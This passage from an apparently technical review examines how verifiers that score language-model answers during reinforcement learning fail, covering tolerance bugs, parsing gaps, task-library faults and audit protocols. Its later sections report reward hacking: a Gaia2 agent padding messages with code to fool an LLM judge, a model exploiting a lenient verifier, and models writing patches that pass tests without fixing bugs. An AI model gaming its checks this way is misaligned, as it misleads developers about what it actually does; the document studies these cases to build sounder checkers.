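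Neither column shows which verifier is best for a given task, because that depends on the forms the task's answers take. The choice still matters, since the two configurations of math-verify gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the pairs. A paper that names math-verify but not its configuration therefore leaves out important information.

Spaces, line breaks and punctuation caused 93.0% of math-verify's failures when it was set to read LaTeX. For example, it accepted one half written as a LaTeX fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. Xin concludes that the main problem is cleaning up strings rather than parsing difficult notation.

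The 93.0% figure partly reflects the test design, because half of the pairs involved spacing or punctuation. The rejection rates are more informative, and they still support the conclusion. In this configuration, math-verify rejected 37% of the pairs with spacing or punctuation edits and about 3% of the others. In the plain-expression configuration, the rates were 50% and 38%, so cleaning up spacing and punctuation would leave much of the problem unsolved.

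Constructed edits show where a verifier fails, but not how often it will fail in use, because it isn't known how often a given model makes each change, such as ending its answer with a full stop. Huang and colleagues measured a 14% rejection rate on real responses for their datasets. Developers need constructed edits to find faults, and failure rates on real responses to decide which faults to fix first.

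### Verdicts that never arrive

The SymPy verifier in Xin's table never rejected an equivalent answer. Whenever it failed, it returned no verdict, usually because it couldn't parse the answer. It returned no verdict for any set or unreduced fraction.

Coverage measures this separately:

coverage = verdicts returned / all inputs

Without it, the error rates can be badly misleading. A false-negative rate calculated only from returned verdicts would be zero for this verifier, although it failed to recognise almost 13% of correct answers. A crash can also be mistaken for a sound rejection. In Ray's replay, jsonschema, a library that checks the structure of data, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls because it couldn't parse any of them. Its false-positive rate and its coverage were therefore both zero. Xin reports such cells as "N/A", not 0%.

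When a checker returns no verdict, the training program still has to assign a reward, usually 0. A correct answer that crashes the checker then has the same effect on the model as a false negative. Developers still need to distinguish the two, because a parsing failure requires a better parser and a wrong rejection requires a better comparison rule. NVIDIA therefore recommends separating answer extraction from comparison and recording whether the code found an answer.

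### The off-by-one fault

Xin's audit also explains the odd bug mentioned near the start, in which a verifier accepts answers that are off by one once the reference reaches 10,000. The SymPy verifier allows a relative tolerance, t, so it accepts a response when

|response − reference| ≤ t × |reference|

If the response is off by one, the left side is 1. The verifier accepts it when 1 ≤ t × |reference|, which is the same as

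|reference| ≥ 1/t

With t = 0.0001, the threshold is 10,000, which matches the measurements. The verifier rejected all 1,081 off-by-one answers whose references were below 10,000 and accepted all 206 whose references were 10,000 or more. Its overall error rate of 16.0% therefore depends on the mix of small and large answers in the test. The other three verifiers accepted none of the off-by-one answers.

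This verifier accepts an error of e once the reference answer reaches e/t, so when the reference answer is one million, it accepts any answer within 100 of that.

A fault like this may appear only on hard instances. In Reasoning Gym's hard leg-counting setting, a problem with 25 kinds of animal, 128 of each and four legs per animal has 12,800 legs in total. A checker with this tolerance would accept only the correct answer on the easy setting but many slightly wrong answers on the hard one.

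A smaller relative tolerance only raises the size at which off-by-one answers start to pass. NVIDIA's example code uses one part in a million, so these errors pass from about a million upwards, although the guide tells developers to choose a tolerance that suits the task. If the answer is a whole number, the checker should require an exact match. If the prompt asks for two decimal places, a fixed tolerance of 0.005 works for answers of any size.

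The property "the reference plus one fails" exposes the fault immediately, but only if the test includes references on both sides of the threshold.

### How much a clean test proves

The earlier calculation for second solvers, in which 3,000 clean instances put the disagreement rate below 0.1%, also works for a checker's errors. If a checker gives the wrong verdict on a share p of randomly drawn cases, the chance of seeing no error in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

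p ≈ 3/n

since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A developer who sees no errors in n cases can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n.

The bound applies only to the distribution that produced the cases. Three thousand clean results on easy leg-counting problems give no bound for problems with totals above 10,000. Random cases can also miss a fault that is rarely triggered. If one case in 10,000 would expose the fault, 3,000 random cases have only about a 26% chance of including one. It therefore helps to draw cases separately for each kind of edit and each difficulty setting.

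Ray's paper gives a 95% interval of 0 to 0 for the strict checkers' false-positive rates. It computes the interval by resampling the observed results, which contain no false positives, so every resample also has a rate of zero. The 3/n rule would give an upper limit of 2.5% for the 120 wrong arithmetic responses in one seed and 5% for the 60 in the replay. Even these limits assume that the responses are random draws, although they were written from templates.

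Because a model's responses change during training, the 3/n bound is better suited to random errors than to errors the model can learn to trigger.

### Bugs in published task libraries

Users have found bugs in Reasoning Gym even though its tasks have unit tests. In its Countdown task, the generator writes a solution with the placeholders x0, x1, x2 and so on, then replaces each with a number. With more than ten numbers, replacing x1 also changed the beginning of x10, so if x1 stood for 251, x10 became 2510. *Fix(reasoning_gym/games/countdown): Resolve SymPy parsing conflict for 10+ input numbers* (asaberui1, 2025) repaired this and, at a maintainer's request, added a test that uses 11 numbers. On the old code, the new test failed and the nine others in the same file passed, so checking whether the reference solution reaches its target exposed the bug only on a larger instance.

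Another user, RawthiL, reported a false negative in *Codeio misleading prompts*. The model must predict a program's output and give it as a JSON object, but the stored answer is a plain list, [0, 11, 91]. A model that put the same three numbers in a JSON object scored 0, though its keys also didn't quite match the prompt's instructions.

In the widest check of such libraries, Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026, *Reasoning Core*) confirmed serious faults in the default settings of 13 of Reasoning Gym's 105 tasks and nine of SynLogic's generators. They reviewed the code and a sample of problems with the help of language models, rather than fuzzing. Because they develop a competing library and the audit was not blinded, the counts are no basis for ranking the libraries. But they name the exact version of the code and describe each fault, so anyone can check their findings.

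Four of the 13 faults in Reasoning Gym were in the scoring. The table lists three of them, along with the faults from the two reports above, and gives a simple test that should expose each.

| Task | Fault | Test that should expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Game of Life halting | Any non-empty answer gets full credit | Submit the opposite answer |
| Integration | An integral that nobody has worked out can pass | Submit the question as the answer |
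| BoxNet, a planning task | The scorer skips invalid moves and ignores conflicts | Add an invalid move to a valid plan |
| Countdown | Wrong stored solution with more than ten numbers | Submit the reference at every size |
| Code output | The prompt and the stored answer use different formats | Submit the answer in the requested format |

The first fault, which is easy to introduce and overlook, is in the scorer for a Game of Life task. The task is to determine whether a given pattern in this grid simulation stops changing, and the answer is "True" or "False". The scorer converted both the response and the reference to Python booleans. Python treats every non-empty string as true, including "False", so any non-empty response matched the reference.

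The fourth scoring fault is in a task based on the board game Go. The generator stores a capturing move and then adds a random stone. It checks that the stored move is still legal but not that it still captures anything. Finding this fault takes a second program that implements the rules of Go, not just a simple edit.

The other nine faults were in the reference answers or the prompts, which tests of the checker don't cover. SynLogic's futoshiki puzzles, which have inequality signs between some cells, are an example. The generator chose each sign at random without looking at the stored solution, so with the default four signs, only one stored solution in 16 satisfies them all. The reference still passes a checker that compares responses with the stored grid, but a checker that tests the signs will reject a reference within the first few instances.

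### Test suites in use

Every generator in Sileo and colleagues' own library comes with automatic tests that check that the reference answer gets full credit, that the scorer rejects at least one unrelated answer, and that empty or malformed answers don't crash it. The second test should catch the Game of Life fault. Sileo and colleagues note that the tests cover only basic connections between generator and scorer, and don't establish that an answer is right or unique.

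*Anchor* (2026) reports two similar checks on 300 generated tasks. An agent that did nothing scored zero on all of them, and replaying the reference solution earned full reward on all of them. These results rule out tasks that are already complete at the start and reference solutions that fail, but a checker that rewards any activity would pass both tests. The paper therefore adds other checks, including one in which a language model compares the instructions, the verifier and the reference solution.

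NVIDIA's *Development Setup* requires contributors to NeMo Gym to supply at least one test for each server, the component that contains a task's verifier. A developer could meet that rule with the reference test alone. The company's guide to verifiers recommends a wider set of tests, covering a correct answer, a valid alternative form, a near miss that must fail, malformed and ambiguous answers, and a response with several final-answer markers. Neither document reports how many faults such tests catch.

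A reference test that uses the same text as both reference and response can't reveal whether the checker has swapped them. Open-R1, an open-source project to reproduce DeepSeek's R1 model, had this bug in its mathematics reward, which passed the two to the comparison function in the wrong order. *Fix accuracy reward for math* (lewtun, 2025) corrected the order and also improved the parsing of plain numbers such as "6". A test that uses two different but equivalent forms of the answer might catch the error.

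### Compute and labour

These tests take little computing power. Ray ran everything locally without a GPU. Xin used five ordinary computing nodes and limited each comparison to five seconds, so the 307,420 verdicts took at most about 427 processor-hours. One of Helff and colleagues' training runs took about 3,000 GPU-hours. A puzzle checker that takes a millisecond can mark a million responses in 17 minutes.

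Most of the work is deciding what the checker should accept. Someone has to decide whether "16 legs" is a correct answer before a test can enforce that decision. Xin calls the assignment of formats to verifiers a judgement and published it so that others can dispute it. Writing the four properties for one puzzle probably takes a few hours, and other tasks with the same type of answer can reuse much of the code.

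Tracing failures takes longer. Sileo and colleagues reproduced each confirmed failure by hand, reduced it to a minimal example and added a regression test. The Countdown fix was a small code change but took 15 days from proposal to acceptance.

The harmless rewrites also need to be run again after each repair, because a rule that blocks wrong answers can reject correct ones too. Ray's marker rule removed 72 of the 100 false positives in the arithmetic test, but it would also reject a reply containing only "16".

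## Adversarial audits of the checker by models, people and training runs

Random tests estimate how often a checker errs on a given set of responses. In an audit, a person, a model or a training run searches for wrong responses that the checker accepts and correct ones that it rejects, using each result to guide the next attempt. The 3/n rule doesn't apply to an audit that finds no errors, because its cases aren't a random sample.

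Most published audits cover programming, engineering and office tasks, not procedural puzzles. Their methods also work for puzzle checkers, but the fault rates may differ because a puzzle checker usually reads one short answer, while the audited checkers inspect whole folders of files. But a generator uses the same checker for every instance, so a single fault can affect all of them.

Small puzzles also allow an exhaustive audit. An auditor can run the checker on all 288 completed 4-by-4 Sudoku grids, and if the puzzle has one solution, the checker should accept exactly one grid. A checker that ignores the puzzle's given digits would accept all 288.

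### A protocol

The studies in this section suggest five rules:

1. Label each test answer as right or wrong before running the checker, so that its verdict can't influence the label.
2. Keep separate sets of reference answers, other valid answers and defective answers, and report the results for each.
3. Delete one rule at a time from the checker and confirm that at least one verdict changes.
4. Count a suspected fault only after running the checker on an answer that triggers it.
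5. Test the auditor on a sound checker and on one with a planted fault.

The third rule checks the test answers themselves. If deleting one of the checker's rules changes no verdict, the set lacks a defective answer that breaks only that rule, such as 7 + 7 + 7 + 5 in the earlier Countdown example.

### Faults in 27 of 82 tasks

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, audited existing checkers because they needed reliable verdicts for judging checkers written by AI. One audit covered 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work. The checkers for these tasks total about 43,000 lines of code. A language-model agent read the code and reported suspected faults. A second agent tried to refute each report, and any doubt counted as a refutation.

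| Stage | Suspected faults |
|---|---|
| Reported by the first agent | 723 |
| Cited code that exists | 715 |
| Survived the second agent | 158 |
| Tested by running the checker | 70 |
| Confirmed | 36 |

The confirmed faults were in 27 of the 82 tasks. Two of the other tests refuted the report, one failed to run, and 31 were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't get full marks in the researchers' setup. Since 36 of the 38 clear results confirmed the report, many of the untested reports are probably correct too. Including them would raise the count to 62 tasks. The second agent may also have rejected real faults, since nobody tested the reports it refuted.

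As a control, the researchers ran the first agent on a checker written to be correct and on one with a planted fault. The agent reported nothing on the first and found the fault in the second. This is reassuring, but one planted fault is too few to estimate how many faults the agent misses. With a short puzzle checker, a developer could plant 20 different faults and count how many the agent finds.

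Of the 158 reports that survived, 91 described checkers that were too lenient and 29 described ones that were too strict. The rest described missing checks, crashes or inconsistent behavior. Some lenient checkers compared totals without looking at the entries behind them, and one searched a program's text for expected phrases instead of running it. Another gave credit for correct items in a list but didn't penalize wrong ones. A checker for a puzzle that asks for every prime below 50 could easily have this last fault.

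The same team's work on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, shows why someone has to review apparent checker errors. The official tests accepted 44 of 133 deliberately damaged solutions, but 34 of those still met every requirement, in some cases because the damage had removed only a printed message. Counting all 44 as checker errors would have overstated the number of errors more than fourfold.

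### Constructed test sets

In *EngiWorld*, Gao, Qu and colleagues (2026) validated the checkers for a benchmark of 1,301 engineering tasks with the protocol's three sets. Task authors labelled the alternative and defective submissions in advance, and a second annotator reviewed the labels without relying on the checker's output. The checkers accepted all 96 reference solutions and 85 alternative ones, and rejected all 42 defective ones.

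The perfect score is only weak evidence that the checker isn't too lenient, because none of the defective submissions was a plausible design with a mistake in it. They were either empty or reported measurements without the design files. The 96 reference solutions passed "after review and repair", but the paper doesn't report how many failed at first. That number would have indicated how many tasks outside the sample might need repairs.

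Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*, used much harder defective answers. In their tasks, a model must write a program that reproduces the output of existing scientific software. They adjusted their checker until it made no errors on 35,873 constructed cases, then froze it and built 1,200 new cases from 100 tasks. The checker's verdicts matched the labels on 99.25% of the new cases. It accepted 3 of 800 invalid outputs and rejected 6 of 400 valid ones.

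If the adjustment cases had been a fair sample, zero errors in 35,873 would have put the error rate below 0.01%. The rate on the fresh cases was 0.75%. Some of the difference may come from new kinds of damage, but a checker will do well on the cases its developers used to improve it.

The checker also did worse on three-dimensional shapes than it did overall. All six false rejections were in this category, where it accepted only 18 of 24 valid outputs because it sometimes failed to recognise the same surface when it was built from different triangles. Two of the three false acceptances were circuit values that were off by one but within a relative tolerance. The verifier that accepts off-by-one answers above 10,000 has the same fault.

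Two people then reviewed 200 of the cases without seeing the labels or the checker's verdicts. After they settled their disagreements, their judgments differed from the original labels in four cases and from the checker's verdicts in four. Because about 2% of the labels are in doubt, the 99.25% agreement does not measure accuracy precisely.

Li and colleagues also provide some evidence that validation affects training. When they skipped the output-comparison step in building the tasks, 8.0% of the tasks were invalid. Their model scored 47.9% on Terminal-Bench 2 before training, 48.3% after fine-tuning on successful solutions to that set, and 53.6% after fine-tuning on successful solutions to the fully validated set. An 8% share of invalid tasks seems too small to have erased nearly the whole gain, and the researchers note that the amount of training text may also have differed.

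### Reviewing a trained model's answers

Constructed answers may not resemble what a model writes after training. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) therefore reviewed answers from a trained model. They made false mathematical statements by removing an assumption from true theorems, and trained the model to find counterexamples. For each statement, a language model wrote a Python program to check that a proposed counterexample meets the remaining assumptions and violates the conclusion.

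One of the researchers judged 177 responses from trained models by hand and agreed with 97.7% of the verdicts. The checker had accepted 101 responses, of which 99 were valid, and rejected 76, of which 74 were invalid. The four errors had different causes:

- An accepted example did not break the conclusion.
- Another accepted example was not properly constructed.
- A valid example failed because the prompt described the required format incorrectly.
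- One "false" statement was still true without the missing assumption. The model correctly answered that there was no counterexample, and the checker rejected this.

The last two cases are faults in the prompt and the instance, so reading the checker's code would not have revealed them. Zouak and colleagues report that no error came from an incorrect checker. This is hard to reconcile with the first case, because the checker is supposed to test the conclusion.

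Their false-accept rate of 2% is the share of accepted responses that were wrong. It differs from the false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong responses that the checker accepts. The two rates can differ widely when the model is good. For example, if a checker accepts 90% of responses, 2% of those are wrong, and nearly all the rejected ones are wrong, it accepts about 16% of the wrong responses. The sample is also small, with 2 errors in 101 accepted responses, so the true share could be as high as 7%. Only one person judged the responses.

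### A training run as an audit

Reinforcement learning searches for responses that the checker rewards, so a trial run can uncover faults that nobody thought to test for. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *Gaia2*, a benchmark in which an agent carries out tasks on a simulated phone. The verifier compares the agent's actions with a reference list, using exact checks for details such as email identifiers and a language-model judge for free text.

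When the researchers used this verifier as a training reward, the agent learned to pass search tasks by filling its final message with increasingly complex code. The judge accepted these messages even though they contained no useful answer. The researchers added a general check on writing style and report that the check stopped the behavior in later runs.

They had also tested the verifier on altered reference actions, but they point out that such tests "only catch anticipated behaviors". In a further check on 450 hand-labelled attempts, about 1% of the attempts the verifier accepted were failures, and it rejected about 5% of the successful ones. Those attempts came from various models doing the benchmark, so the figures describe ordinary responses and are less informative about a model that has trained for thousands of attempts to satisfy this particular verifier.

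A puzzle checker that uses no language-model judge can't have this fault, but it may have others that a training run would expose. The training reward alone may not reveal them, so developers usually also log an oracle reward from a stricter checker. If the training reward rises while the oracle reward stalls or falls, developers should read the responses that only the training checker accepts.

Arunkumar and colleagues trained a model with weakened verifiers in their experiments on explaining access-control decisions. One of these verifiers gave credit for each relevant feature the model named but didn't penalize irrelevant ones, much like the list checker in Agents' Last Exam. The score from this verifier rose to 0.974 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.692. Training with the exact verifier raised the true score to 0.871 on average. The result with the weakened verifier comes from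 a single run, but it shows that a model can learn to exploit a class of fault that auditors find in real checkers.

Their runs also show that the developer's choice of statistics to watch matters. With the other lenient verifier, which the model exploited by padding its explanations, the number of features named stood out from that in every other run within the first 50 of 150 steps. Word count stayed normal, so tracking response length would not have revealed the problem.

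A short trial run reveals only the exploits a model learns quickly. In Helff and colleagues' experiment on the train puzzles, the gap between the two scores opened after about 250 steps, and Huang and colleagues' model took about 450 iterations to learn to fool its second verifier. A 100-step trial would have missed both, so it is safer to keep logging the oracle reward throughout the main run.

For most puzzles, running a second, stricter checker adds little computation. Zouak and colleagues' checker takes about 132 milliseconds per response, and one of their nine-hour training runs produces about 56,000 responses. A second checker of the same speed would add about two hours on one processor. If the stricter checker is much slower, it can score only a sample of the responses. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) also uses such checks to correct the reward during training.

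Some tasks have no exact checker whose verdicts can be logged. For medical and science questions, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead compares the training reward with the majority vote of a reference panel. A model trained with a weak verifier peaked at step 200, while one trained with a stronger verifier kept improving until the end of training. The panel can also be wrong, so a gap between the two rewards is a reason to read the responses rather than proof of exploitation.

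### Stronger attackers and faulty repairs

An audit's result depends on who carries it out. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had language models try to write patches that passed a task's tests without fixing the bug, using 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Rajan counted a patch as a successful attack only if it passed the tests and behaved differently from the reference fix when run.

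Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22% of the tasks. With the same prompt and tests, the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 58% over three runs and succeeded on 35 of the 49 tasks in at least one run. These figures may overstate the number of faulty tests, because a patch can behave differently from the reference and still be acceptable. But the share also rose, from 8% to 22%, on inputs described in the bug report, where a difference is more likely to matter.

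A checker that passes an audit today may therefore fail one next year. The model in training also changes, and it makes far more attempts than an auditor. Repeating the audit with the strongest available model and with responses from later in training reduces this risk.

Attackers also mislabel correct fixes as exploits. When Rajan didn't show Sonnet 5.5 the reference fix, 31% of its passing "exploits" were that fix. Blocking those patches would have meant rejecting correct answers.

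Repairs to a checker can also make it reject correct answers. Rajan asked a model to write new tests that would block the known exploits, and the reference fix failed 61.9% of them. Another model judged that seven tasks had been repaired, but running the tests showed that only one had. Developers should therefore run each new rule on the exploit, the reference answer and the alternative valid answers before relying on it.

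Replacing the whole checker with one written by a model carries a similar risk. On Terminal-Bench, the checkers generated by Zhang and colleagues' system accepted only 45% of the reference solutions but rejected 97% of the attempts that did nothing. When the official checkers erred, they tended to accept wrong solutions. Comparing a generated checker with the existing one could therefore help find faults in both, but using the generated checker as the reward would give many correct solutions a score of 0.

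### Money, labour and compute

The studies report costs for different parts of the work, so the figures are not directly comparable.

| Work | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Three attacks on 49 programming tasks with Sonnet 5.5, plus checks that the patches were wrong | $14.36 in model fees and a few hours of computing |
| Repairing or retiring 480 tasks in another programming benchmark, SWE-bench Pro | 404 engineer-hours |
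| One training run on counterexamples | About nine hours on one consumer GPU |
| Building 3,000 scientific-software tasks, with no separate figure for the audit | About 336 person-hours |

Finding faults now takes little work compared with fixing them. Rajan cites the SWE-bench Pro repairs, which took an engineer about 50 minutes per task. A procedural generator needs that work only once per checker, however many instances it produces.
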